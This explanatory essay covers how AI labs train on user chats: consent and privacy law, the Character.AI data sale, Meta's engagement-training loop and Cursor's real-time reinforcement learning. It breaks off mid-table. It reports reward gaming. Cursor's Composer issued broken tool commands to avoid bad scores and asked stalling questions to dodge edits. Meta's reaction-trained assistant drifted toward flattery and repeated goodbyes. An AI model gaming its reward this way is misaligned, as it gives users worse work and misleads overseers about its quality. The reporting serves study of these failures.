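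Some people who don't opt out probably noticed the setting and were content with it, so inertia doesn't explain every case. In the same survey, 74% of people were not at all or only slightly concerned about companies training on a user's chats. It worried them less than any of the other nine risks they rated.

It is less clear how far their lack of concern rests on a correct understanding. When Malki and colleagues showed people a mock-up of an opt-out switch, 54% correctly said it would stop future training but leave whatever the model had already learned. Another 36% thought it would also remove what the model had learned from them. This second group may have seen less reason to opt out quickly because they believed they could undo the training later.

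People's stated preferences are also a poor guide to their behaviour. Almost 70% of those in the survey were not at all willing to share personal photographs with a chatbot, even when relevant to the task, yet OpenAI counted 130 million users of its image generator in one week. These were different groups of people, and not every user uploaded a photograph. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that 82% of the 300 American ChatGPT users surveyed considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, but that their behaviour didn't reflect this.

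The 7% figure comes from one small sample of paid online survey takers and relies on their memory. A lab's own records would be far better evidence. The rate may well differ between a settings menu that users have to look for and a pop-up like Anthropic's that everyone sees.

Suppose a viral feature brings in 10 million new users, and some of them refuse to let the lab train on their chats. The refusal rates here are invented for illustration.

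| Share who refuse | People whose data the lab can train on | Expected cases of a fault that affects one user in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5 million | 95 |
| 20% | 8 million | 80 |
| 70% | 3 million | 30 |

For common questions, even the last row leaves more than enough data. If the lab wants to know which of two picture styles people prefer, a random sample of 3 million people gives the answer to within about 0.06 percentage points. Another 6.5 million people would narrow this to about 0.03 points, an improvement too small to matter. The loss is more serious for rare faults, where 30 examples may be too few to show a pattern.

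However, the people who refuse probably aren't a random sample. Suppose a million of the new users ask about their health, and they refuse more often than others. If 90% of them refuse when the overall rate is 70%, only 100,000 remain among the 3 million, and their share of the data falls from 10% to about 3%. If 15% of them refuse when the overall rate is 5%, their share is still about 9%. A low refusal rate therefore helps a lab mostly by keeping the sample balanced.

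### The case for training by default

The best argument for an opt-out default is that a model trained mainly on volunteers' data could serve other users worse. People who volunteer may be more technical, less concerned about privacy or more enthusiastic about AI than those who don't. Microsoft makes a version of this argument when it says that more varied conversations help Copilot with regional languages and cultural references.

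The same problem applies to Anthropic's point about scams and abuse. A classifier, software that sorts messages into categories such as harmful and harmless, needs examples of each. Scammers are unlikely to volunteer their chats, so a lab that relied on volunteers could miss the examples it most needs.

But an opt-out default doesn't fully solve either problem. A careful scammer can opt out too, and Anthropic's exception for flagged conversations already provides examples of abuse without training on everyone's chats. The exemption for business customers also weakens the argument that an opt-out default makes the data representative, because it removes a large and unusual group for commercial reasons. If labs can work around that gap, they can probably work around others, for instance by paying a balanced panel of people for their chats or giving extra weight to groups that rarely opt in.

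King and colleagues would require labs to ask users to opt in. They argue that users can't meaningfully agree to something they haven't noticed and whose risks they can't estimate, particularly when a long chat about an illness reveals far more than a search query. This rule would reduce a lab's data, but as the illustration shows, the lab could lose most of its contributors and still have millions. Requiring users to choose, with no answer preselected, would be a reasonable compromise. It would reach people who never open a settings menu, and those who don't mind training could agree with one click.

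### What the law requires

In the European Union, a company needs a legal basis under the GDPR to train on personal data. Labs generally rely on legitimate interest, and King and colleagues found that every company in their sample that referred to the GDPR claimed this basis. To use it, a company must have a lawful aim, need the data to achieve that aim, and show that the interests and rights of the people concerned don't outweigh it. Consent is a separate basis, and Jarovsky argued that people who upload a photograph give OpenAI their consent.

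People can object to processing on this basis, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. An opt-out switch is a convenient way to honour that right, so European law doesn't generally require labs to ask first. The law is stricter about information on health, religion, sexuality and similar matters, for which a company usually needs explicit consent or another specific exception. Chats contain a lot of this information, and a lab can't easily separate it from the rest.

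Italy's data protection authority was the first to test these rules on a large chatbot, temporarily blocking ChatGPT in March 2023. Tao and colleagues found that about a month later, OpenAI expanded its policy to explain its legal basis and its use of data for training, and added documents on how to opt out. The authority later fined OpenAI €15 million for processing personal data without an adequate legal basis and for telling people too little about it. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal.

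In August 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission took the social network X to court for using Europeans' data to train the chatbot Grok, and X suspended the practice. Nearly three months later, Grok's developer, xAI, added a section for European users to its privacy policy.

Meta had more success in Germany, where the Higher Regional Court of Cologne in May 2025 refused a consumer group's request to stop it from training on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram. In a preliminary assessment, the court accepted that Meta could rely on legitimate interest, partly because users could object. However, training on public posts is easier to justify than training on private chats or family photographs, because anyone could already see the posts.

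The United States has no general federal privacy law. King and colleagues consider California's Consumer Privacy Act the strongest state law. It gives residents the right to see, correct and delete their data, to stop a company from selling or sharing it, and to limit the use of sensitive information. It also ties the use of data to the purpose the company collected it for. But it doesn't prohibit collection or specifically require a lab to ask before training on chats. A separate California law on training data took effect in 2026, but it only requires developers to publish high-level summaries, so King and colleagues expected it to have little impact.

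The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act when a company misleads people about their data. In February 2024 it warned that a company might be acting unfairly or deceptively if it began using people's data for AI training and told them only through a quiet, retroactive change to its terms. It had previously required three companies to delete improperly used data and the algorithms they had built with it. When King and colleagues wrote, it had not taken such action against any large chatbot developer over privacy.

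The changes at Anthropic and GitHub don't fit the FTC's warning well, because both companies announced them in advance, gave people a way to refuse, and applied them mainly to future activity. Anthropic's rule on resumed chats comes closest to a retroactive change, since a person who adds one message to an old conversation may not realise that the whole conversation could now become training data.

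Kentucky made a stronger allegation of this kind in January 2026 when it sued Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI. According to the legal commentary site Mondaq, the state accused the company of "retroactively repurposing user data" to refine its language model and of hiding how it used children's data. Within a year, a different court was considering what should happen to that data.

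### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI lets people design characters and talk to them. Its owner entered bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to the *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), and put its assets up for sale. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million that belonged to minors. The chats included sexual conversations and discussions of self-harm and eating disorders with characters that posed as therapists or doctors. Each chat came with the user's profile and internet address, and some came with a risk score the company had assigned.

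Character.AI's privacy policy had told users, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." The company argued that the policy still allowed it to transfer users' data with the business. According to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), the Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog and a group of states asked for an independent privacy ombudsman to advise the court. The judge encouraged the company to consider one but didn't require it.

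The states also proposed nine conditions for handling users' data. The company's standard sale contract contained none of them, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026). The leading bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, was formed one day before Character.AI selected it. Its contract depended on a court order allowing the chats to move without further consent from users, according to *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026). The contract's promises about users' privacy ended when the sale closed.

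In late November, attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed these terms. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026) names them all. They objected that the buyer wouldn't have to follow the old privacy policy or honour requests to delete data. If they were right, a contract between two companies would have overridden a user's choice of privacy setting.

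Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denied that it was selling data to a data buyer. It said that chats were moving with the service so that people could keep their accounts and characters. It also said that no accounts or data belonging to users under 18 would be transferred. This meets the states' most serious objection, but the company didn't say in the announcement whether the new owner may train on the adults' chats.

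The price also roughly indicates what such data is worth. The whole bid came to about $1.50 for each of the 21 million American accounts, and it covered the brand, the apps and the AI models as well as the chats. Lawsuits and the pressure of bankruptcy will have lowered the price, and chats with fictional characters may be less useful to a frontier lab than coding sessions. Still, if companies were desperate for large stores of personal conversations, the bids would probably have been higher.

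The sale still needs the court's approval, and the judge has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December 2026.

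## How does user feedback change a model?

Meta runs a service much like Character.AI's on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and uses some of the chats to improve the underlying model. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes this process over 15 versions of the model, in unusual detail for a training loop that uses live users' chats.

Meta started from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, its openly released language model. It tested the first seven versions mostly in-house, opened the service to the public on 29 July 2024, and then released eight more versions, 19 to 41 days apart. The goal was to increase engagement, meaning how many days people chatted and how much they chatted on those days.

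### From chats to training data

Each release produces millions of conversations, which Meta logs. There are far too many to train on, so Meta cuts them down in three steps:

1. **Filtering.** Software removes unsafe conversations and checks for details that could identify someone.
2. **Removing near-duplicates.** A small model turns each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. Meta groups the prompts into clusters and drops those that lie too near another.
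3. **Rebalancing.** At least 10% of the sample must come from the start of a conversation, because first impressions matter, and no character may supply more than 3%, however popular it is. Meta also adjusts the mix of languages, regions, purposes and conversation lengths.

A prompt here includes the character's description and the whole conversation so far, both the user's messages and the model's replies.

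Paid annotators then review these chats, along with others that staff and contractors have had with the model. They usually see two replies and pick the more engaging one. They also flag needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite poor replies. In some sessions they chat with the character themselves and judge each reply. Meta discards pairs whose replies differ too much in length or number of emojis, since training on them might make the model favor longer replies.

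### Turning choices into scores

The annotators' choices train a reward model by the usual method, called Bradley-Terry after two statisticians who published it in 1952. For each pair of replies, training tries to reduce this quantity, known as the loss:

L = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

Here *x* is the prompt, *y_c* is the reply the annotator chose, and *y_r* is the one the annotator rejected. *r* is the reward model's score for a reply, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) converts the difference in scores into the predicted probability of that choice. The loss, which uses the natural logarithm, is close to zero when the chosen reply scores much higher than the rejected one and large when it scores much lower.

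Suppose a user asks a chatbot playing a grumpy ship's cook what is for dinner. One reply complains about the stew and the other lists its ingredients. The annotator chooses the complaint. If the reward model scores the complaint 2.0 and the list 0.5, the difference is 1.5, which gives the annotator's choice a probability of 0.82 and a loss of 0.20. If the scores were reversed, the probability would fall to 0.18 and the loss would rise to 1.70. The gradient on the scores is proportional to one minus the probability, so it is about four and a half times as large for the wrong prediction as for the right one.

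Meta also trains a second reward model that compares two replies and selects the better one. The first reward model supplies the scores for training. Meta uses both to check the resulting chat model, because exploiting the quirks of one reward model may not work on the other.

Even paid annotators often disagree about what is engaging. In one experiment, three annotators judged every pair. Training raised the first reward model's accuracy from about 67% to 71% on the pairs where all three agreed. Its accuracy barely changed from 59% when measured against a single annotator's judgement, chosen at random. Meta could still train on single judgements, because their errors partly cancel out over many pairs, but it needed the unanimous ones to see whether training had worked.

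### Predicting a thumbs-up

Meta also trained classifiers on what users did after a reply. Each classifier estimates the probability of one action from the prompt and the reply. Meta tried five actions: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, reacting with "love", giving a thumbs-up, giving a thumbs-down, and writing feedback.

A classifier that predicts a user will take an action with probability *p* has a loss of −log *p* if the user takes the action and −log(1 − *p*) if not. For example, if it predicts a 90% chance that the user will continue, its loss is 0.11 when the user continues and 2.30 when the user leaves. The usage log records what the user did, so no annotator is needed.

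Meta kept only the classifiers for continuing and for a thumbs-up, which performed most consistently. In a small study, they ranked versions of the model much as the main reward model did. Even these two served only to help choose training examples, because Nie and colleagues found several biases that a model could exploit if it trained on them directly:

- Users often give no thumbs-up to a clarifying question and save it for the final answer, so the classifier marks down useful questions.
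- Many thumbs-ups come at the end of a chat, among thanks and good-nights, so it favours flattery.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs greatly between, say, romantic role-play and image requests. A classifier can predict well just by recognising the type of chat.
- A user's mood earlier in the conversation influences the prediction more than it should, at the expense of the reply itself.

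Another team at Meta did use a reaction as a direct reward, in the company's general assistant, Meta AI. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to predict love reactions, which users gave to about 0.1% of messages. The training set had a million examples, 100,000 of them with a love reaction. Meta would need about 100 million messages to collect 100,000 love reactions at that rate, and only a service with a very large user base can supply that many.

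The team then trained versions of the assistant to earn predicted love reactions as well as high scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, a small weight on love reactions raised them by 9.7%, and a weight three times as large raised them by 28%. But the helpfulness score fell by 4% with the smaller weight and 16% with the larger one. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the more heavily weighted version, because people tend to give love reactions to friendly farewells. Some users who typed gibberish got repeated goodbyes.

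The classifier worked better for predicting how users would react. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant that hadn't trained on it, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the love reactions users later gave. A signal can therefore be good enough to compare finished models and still be a poor training target, even apart from the harm that training for approval can do.

### Training and testing a new version

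After training the reward models, Meta builds a set of good replies for the character model to imitate. For each prompt, it picks a suitable model from a pool, generates several replies and keeps the highest-scoring one if its score passes a threshold. The pool includes versions with 405 billion weights, which Meta doesn't deploy because the smaller ones run more efficiently. The predictions of whether a user will continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up help to rank the replies. This method, called rejection sampling, generates new replies, so the training set need not include the one that the user originally saw.

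Meta then trains the chat model in three stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the selected replies, mixed with safety examples, fixes for known faults, and general material from Llama 3.1 that helps preserve other skills. The second is a small round of direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model. Meta uses this second stage for urgent fixes to safety and style.

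In the last stage, the chat model writes several replies to each prompt and is trained by reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores. A penalty discourages it from drifting too far from a reference version. Meta chose prompts whose replies received widely varying scores. It had planned to concentrate on prompts whose replies scored badly on average, but long conversations get low scores almost regardless of quality, and selecting prompts this way over-represented role-play and romance fourfold.

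Candidate models that pass automatic checks go to an A/B test, in which Meta randomly gives some users the new version and others the current one. Each group usually receives 10% of the traffic, and the test lasts a week. The test measures breadth and depth of engagement. *Breadth* is the average share of days in the test on which people engage. *Depth* is the average amount of engagement, such as messages sent, among those who engage. If the new version wins, Meta deploys it and repeats the process with the new conversations.

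The table shows the results for the eight public versions. The last two columns give the share of prompts on which the reward model scored the new version's reply higher than its predecessor's, first on users' chats and then on internal ones.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Preferred, user traffic | Preferred, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
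| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues summarise the results as showing that seven of the eight models raised engagement. Seven models raised breadth and seven raised depth, but only six raised both, because version 8 lost a little breadth and version 12 lost depth. In four of those six (10, 11, 13 and 14), both gains were too large to plausibly be due to chance.

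Random assignment makes it fairly certain that the new versions caused these gains, but not that users' data did, because Meta changed other things too. Version 9 introduced pictures on request, and Nie and colleagues credit that feature with all of the version's improvement, a 1.7% gain in breadth. In version 10, the model began to offer pictures unprompted, which they call the main reason for the next 2.1%. Part of the flywheel's success therefore came from ordinary product improvements.

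### Version 12

The reward model scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time on user traffic, the highest figure of any version, but only 43.7% of the time on internal traffic. A figure of 50% would mean no difference between the two versions. When users tried version 12, depth fell by 2.9%.

Nie and colleagues diagnose overfitting, meaning the model had learned peculiarities of its training data instead of patterns that hold more widely. A reward model is reliable only for replies similar to those its annotators judged. Reinforcement learning favors whatever replies score highly, and in version 12 it went far enough to produce replies that scored well but were no more engaging.

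Meta's remedy was to watch both figures and keep the preference for a new version below 65%, ideally around 60%. Nie and colleagues write that later versions stayed within this limit, but they also report that version 14 reached 68.1% on user traffic and had the largest gain in breadth. Version 11, before the failure, had also passed 65% and done very well. The gap between the two kinds of traffic looks like a better warning sign, since it was 27 points for version 12 and at most 11 for versions 11 and 14, but one failure is weak evidence for any rule.

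### What Meta's users contributed

Paid annotators, rather than users, supplied the main reward in this loop. Meta chose them because it could control their data, while users' reactions stayed noisy even after heavy filtering. Users mainly contributed fresh prompts, which showed what people currently asked for and where the conversations led.

Those prompts revealed faults that Meta might not have looked for. Users who wrote in Hindi often got replies in English, partly because the reward model favoured English. Meta collected examples of the failure from live traffic and paid people to judge more pairs of replies, to correct the bias. This cut the failure rate from 75% to 1.5% on a deliberately hard test set.

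Meta also ran its final tests on users, and having many of them made the results much more precise. In a small test before the public launch, version 4 gained 2.1% in depth with a margin of error of nearly 4 percentage points, so Meta couldn't tell whether it had improved. The margin for version 15 was 1 point. A company with few users could hire annotators but would still have no good way to check whether the annotators' preferences matched what the public wanted.

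Smaller services can improve a model with relatively little feedback if skilled people provide it. In *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2025), 40 of Airbnb's customer support staff compared pairs of drafted replies during their normal work, said whether they would use one, and pointed out missing information. Training on their judgements from just over 5,000 cases raised the model's helpfulness score from 0.658 to 0.713, compared with 0.691 for training on separately annotated old logs. Airbnb also cut the time needed to update the model from three months to weeks.

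*Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes an internal assistant available to more than 30,000 employees at the chip maker Nvidia. The assistant handled roughly 2,000 queries a week but received only 495 thumbs-downs in three months, fewer than one for every 50 queries. Engineers read these complaints and found 26 questions that had gone to the wrong part of the system. They also expanded the failures they had analysed by hand into 5,000 artificial examples to correct a different fault, in which the assistant made errors such as misreading abbreviations. Training on these examples improved accuracy by 3.7%.

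Both systems do a narrow job, and a general chatbot can fail in many more ways. Still, their results suggest that a lab short of good judgements should consider hiring better judges before it looks for millions more users.

### How fast the data ages

Meta came close to isolating the value of data in one experiment. It trained two copies of the same model, one on prompts from the latest version's traffic and the other on prompts from earlier versions. In an A/B test, the copy trained on the newer prompts had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth.

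The likely reason is that a prompt contains the model's own earlier replies. Once the model changes, its conversations go differently, and old prompts train it to continue conversations it would no longer have. Engineers call data *on-policy* when it comes from the model they are training. The prompts in Meta's better set were nearly on-policy.

Reward models were also less accurate on later data. One trained on judgements up to 23 September 2024 predicted 60.8% of the choices in its newest batch of interactive chats, in which annotators talk to the character themselves. It predicted 50.3% in the next batch, dated 18 October, and 50.0% and 51.3% in those from November and December, where guessing would give 50%. On ready-made conversations, its accuracy fell from 72.5% on the September batch to between 56% and 58% on later ones.

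Adding new judgements restored the reward models' accuracy. On the December interactive chats, it rose from 54.6% to 66.9% once those chats were part of the training set. The updated models remained about as accurate on the older batches, which suggests that the old judgements had not become wrong but were little help in predicting preferences in the new conversations.

This is a reason to keep old data and add to it. At Airbnb, Zhao and colleagues found that a mixture of old and new judgements worked better than new ones alone for picking relevant documents, by 8% on older cases and 4% on recent ones. If Character.AI's chats age as Meta's did, the accounts that keep producing new conversations may be worth more to its buyer for training than the stored chats.

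### Feedback from a one-off surge

Meta's experience suggests that a surge of users helps training for a fairly short time. Meta released a public version every three to six weeks, so a month-long craze would supply fresh prompts for one or two updates. After that, new prompts would have to come from the users who stayed.

Rebalancing would also remove much of the volume. Suppose 900,000 of a million prompts ask for a Studio Ghibli-style portrait, and the lab limits any one style to 3% of its sample, as Meta does with characters. If it keeps all of the other 100,000 prompts, it has room for only about 3,100 portraits. The photographs vary more than the instructions, so a lab might raise the limit, but it would hardly want one cartoon style to make up nine-tenths of its training data.

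Image requests may lose their training value at a different rate from chats. A user's first request in an image craze doesn't depend on any earlier output, so a new model can attempt it too. A correction such as "her face is too round" is more useful at first, but it refers to one model's picture and loses much of its value once the next model draws faces properly.

A surge is better suited to collecting rare reactions. ChatGPT's users made 700 million images in the new generator's first week. If they had reacted to one in a thousand, the rate at which Meta AI's users gave love reactions, OpenAI would have had 700,000 reactions, seven times as many as Han and colleagues used. A surge can also bring in groups the lab has rarely served and expose faults like the English replies to Hindi speakers. The lab would need to check that what it learns from the new users holds for everyone else, since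 version 12 failed after fitting one stream of traffic too closely.

### Coding tools

Programmers give clearer feedback than people who chat for fun. When a coding assistant suggests a change, the user accepts, edits or deletes it, and the tool can check later whether the change is still there. Users have little reason to keep code they don't find useful. The signal is imperfect, because a bug can go unnoticed for years and users may delete good code when plans change, but it concerns a specific piece of work that the user needs.

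Cursor, a popular AI code editor, trains its own model, Composer, on such signals. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the method in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (reinforcement learning). Cursor collects billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) from users' work with the current model. It converts the users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model's weights, tests the new version for any loss of ability, and releases it if the tests go well. One cycle takes about five hours, so almost all the data comes from the version being trained.

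At that speed, a company could learn from a surge in use while it was still happening. The high volume would also help, because Jackson and colleagues found the rewards so noisy that each update needs a large batch of interactions.

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the method increased the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code by 2.28%. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and waiting times by 10.3%. The gains are modest, but they come from the behaviour of working programmers, and a company that can repeat the cycle several times a day may accumulate many of them.

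Composer also learned to exploit flaws in its reward. Cursor originally threw out examples in which the model issued an invalid command to one of its tools, such as the one for reading files. The model then learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting broken commands as failures. Later, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. The rate of edits dropped sharply until Cursor changed the reward. Meta's thumbs-up classifier had the opposite fault of undervaluing clarifying questions, so neither company's signal captured when a question helps.

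Learning from live use supplements Composer's main training. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company started with Kimi K2.5, an existing Chinese model, and trained it further on a large body of code. It then trained the model on many tasks in simulated coding sessions, where the model could try several solutions to each problem and receive a score for each. Computers are predictable enough to simulate well, but the person giving the instructions is much harder to simulate.

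Real use also improves the tests. Cursor built its main benchmark from the sessions of its own engineers, who used the product every day, so it needed no customer data. The typical task requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public benchmarks, and the instructions are much shorter and vaguer.

A model can also train directly on interaction data, without any reward. In *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*, Moon (2026) reports that Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, released Grok 4.5 in July 2026, the first model it had trained with Cursor. Cursor says the training included trillions of tokens of its data, which record how users work with code and software tools. A model that trains on whole sessions can learn the sequence of a programmer's work, including the mistakes and corrections that finished code leaves out.

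Musk's purchase of Cursor for $60 billion suggests that such records can be valuable, though the price also covered a business with many paying subscribers. Semafor expected Cursor's data to help Grok catch up with its rivals in coding. The Cursor editor was renamed Grok Build at the end of November 2026, according to *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026).

The next model also relied on other sources. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* lists supplemental training on anonymised records of work in Cursor. Cursor's own description of that training puts more emphasis on selected model-generated data and high-quality engineering data. For the following stage, the developers had Grok 4.5 produce new worked examples and used automatic checks to remove the bad ones. Once a model is good enough to write its own training examples, the lab can get many more of them without waiting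 for users.

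## Does user data make models more capable or only better liked?

SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.5 on trillions of tokens from Cursor. ChatGPT has far more users than Cursor or any other code editor, so if quantity were enough, OpenAI's chat data would be one of the best training sets in the world.

### A year of messages

By mid-2025, people were sending ChatGPT over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to UNU's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026* reports that this is still the latest daily count OpenAI has published.

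Converting messages into text requires an assumption about their length. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, measured messages in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. A user's opening request averaged 725 characters, and a follow-up containing feedback averaged 272. English has roughly four characters to a token, so these come to about 180 and 70 tokens. At an assumed 100 tokens per message, the total is:

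2.5 billion messages × 365 days × 100 tokens ≈ 91 trillion tokens a year

Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, and ChatGPT's users write roughly six times as much in a year. WildChat's users may write longer messages than most people do on their phones, but ChatGPT messages would need to average only 16 tokens, or about a dozen English words, for a year's worth to match Llama's training set.

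The message count is also out of date. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users when OpenAI published it, and 1.2 billion by November 2026, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). If each person still sends as many messages, the total is now about 4.3 billion a day, or about 156 trillion tokens a year. It may be higher, because OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at first.

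For pre-training, though, most of this text is of little use. People mostly write to ChatGPT about things they don't know or don't want to do themselves. Someone who asks why their bread didn't rise contributes only a question, so a model would learn more about baking from a cookbook that answers it. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that practical guidance, information seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. Technical work is a small part of the total, with coding help at 4.6% of requests (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*).

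Much of the text is also repetitive. Thousands of students paste in the same assignment, and office workers ask for the same polite email. When users paste an article or a page of documentation, the lab may already have it from the web.

How badly a model predicts a token is a rough measure of how much the model can learn from it. A token the model gave a 90% probability carries about 0.15 bits of information, and one it gave a 1% probability carries 6.6 bits. Most ordinary requests are predictable to a model that already handles them well, so by this measure it can learn little from them. But some text that is hard to predict, such as misspellings, order numbers and strangers' surnames, doesn't help the model serve other users.

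Privacy filters remove some of those useless surprises, but also some valuable ones. A detailed account of a rare illness may be just what a medical model lacks, but it may also identify the patient. The model may later repeat the details to someone else if the lab keeps them, but cutting them to protect the patient also removes much of what the model could learn.

A lab that discarded 95% of the year's text for all these reasons would still have about 4.6 trillion tokens, nearly a third of Llama 3.1's training set, so a popular chatbot is unlikely to run short of text. It is harder to use that text to teach the model something it can't already do. To do that, researchers have mostly looked at how users react to bad replies.

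### Can a model learn from complaints?

Complaints are common. Jin and colleagues classified 26.5% of the user messages in WildChat as new attempts that included feedback, such as a correction or a missing detail, and only 1.25% as praise. If ChatGPT's users behave the same way, they send every day more than 600 million messages containing feedback.

Liu and colleagues found that this feedback helped on short questions but not on complex ones. They built several training sets of 20,000 conversations each, using GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than those in the original chats, to write new replies. In one set, it replaced randomly chosen replies. In others, it replaced replies that users had complained about, writing either from scratch or after reading the complaint. The researchers then trained Vicuna and Mistral, two older open models with about 7 billion weights each, to imitate the new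 replies.

The table shows their scores after training on WildChat conversations. MT-Bench has 80 fairly short two-part questions, and WildBench uses longer requests from real users. GPT-4 graded both, and higher scores are better.

| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random replies, rewritten afresh | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
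| Criticised replies, rewritten afresh | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Criticised replies, rewritten using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using users' complaints raised both models' scores on MT-Bench but lowered them on WildBench. Mistral's largest gain on WildBench came from training on a better model's responses to random requests, without user feedback.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to guess at unstated wishes. Suppose a user asks for a chart, gets one, and then asks for a label on the vertical axis. The training example pairs the original request with a labelled chart, so the model learns to add something that wasn't in the request. That helps when a request is vague, but WildBench's requests tend to be explicit.

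Praise also has problems as feedback. In conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, Liu and colleagues found that many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to get harmful answers, so those users were praising the model for breaking its rules.

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that the feedback is better than such results imply and that researchers have been measuring it badly. They had a model revise each of 1,000 replies that users had criticised in real conversations twice, once with the feedback and once without. The feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 53% for Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model.

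They also ran a cleaner version of the experiment by introducing the errors themselves. In one example, they removed the condition from a database command so that it would delete every account instead of only the inactive ones. Across 2,000 damaged answers, feedback explaining how to fix the error raised the share the large model repaired from 86% to 96%, and the small model's share from 43% to 78%. On a smaller sample, the small model gained 32 percentage points from this kind of explanation, 17 from a description of the problem, and 10 from feedback that said only that the answer was wrong.

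The second experiment is more convincing. In the real conversations, an AI grader checked whether each of two revisions did what the user's feedback had asked, but only one had been written with access to that feedback. The grader also agreed less with human judgements there, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the damaged answers. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The figures of 89% and 53% are therefore rough.

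Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested the AI judges that researchers use to compare answers. They selected the real conversations in which only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro choose the better answer without seeing the user's complaint. It chose the corrected answer 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one, tending to reward better style and miss the correction. In the damaged answers, Gemini 3 Flash was also worse at judging errors it couldn't repair alone. A model's grading of its own improvement is therefore least reliable where the user has told it something new.

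This accounts for some of Liu and colleagues' results. Before training any models, they had a reward model compare the two kinds of rewrite on the Chatbot Arena conversations. When it wasn't shown the user's complaint, it scored the complaint-based rewrite higher only 19% of the time, as a judge that overlooks corrections might. But judging errors don't easily explain the table above, because GPT-4 graded both tests and gave the models trained on complaints higher marks on one and lower marks on the other.

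Don-Yehiya and colleagues also didn't train a model. They expect their result to carry over to training, but a complaint that is excellent for repairing one answer can be a poor lesson for answering other people. An AI filter classified only 48% of the complaints in their real conversations as holding a lesson for everyone who might ask the same question. A person who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has a fair complaint, but it shouldn't change the recipes other people get.

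### Filtering and personal taste

Jin and colleagues improved the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 by training it on users' feedback. They rewrote its unsatisfactory replies using what users had said next, then trained it to prefer the rewrites to the originals. They threw out any rewrite that a reward model scored below the original, along with other low-quality examples. Without this filtering, the gain on real users' requests shrank to 2.5 percentage points.

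The filtering probably explains part of the difference from Liu and colleagues' results, since they didn't filter the rewrites this way. But if reward models miss corrections as often as Don-Yehiya and colleagues' judge did, the filter will discard some of the most informative examples.

The next table compares several ways of training the same model. The middle column shows how often an AI judge preferred the model's reply to a real WildChat request over ChatGPT's original reply. The last two columns show scores on standard tests of how well a model answers general requests, also graded by AI.

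| Training method | Real users' requests | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
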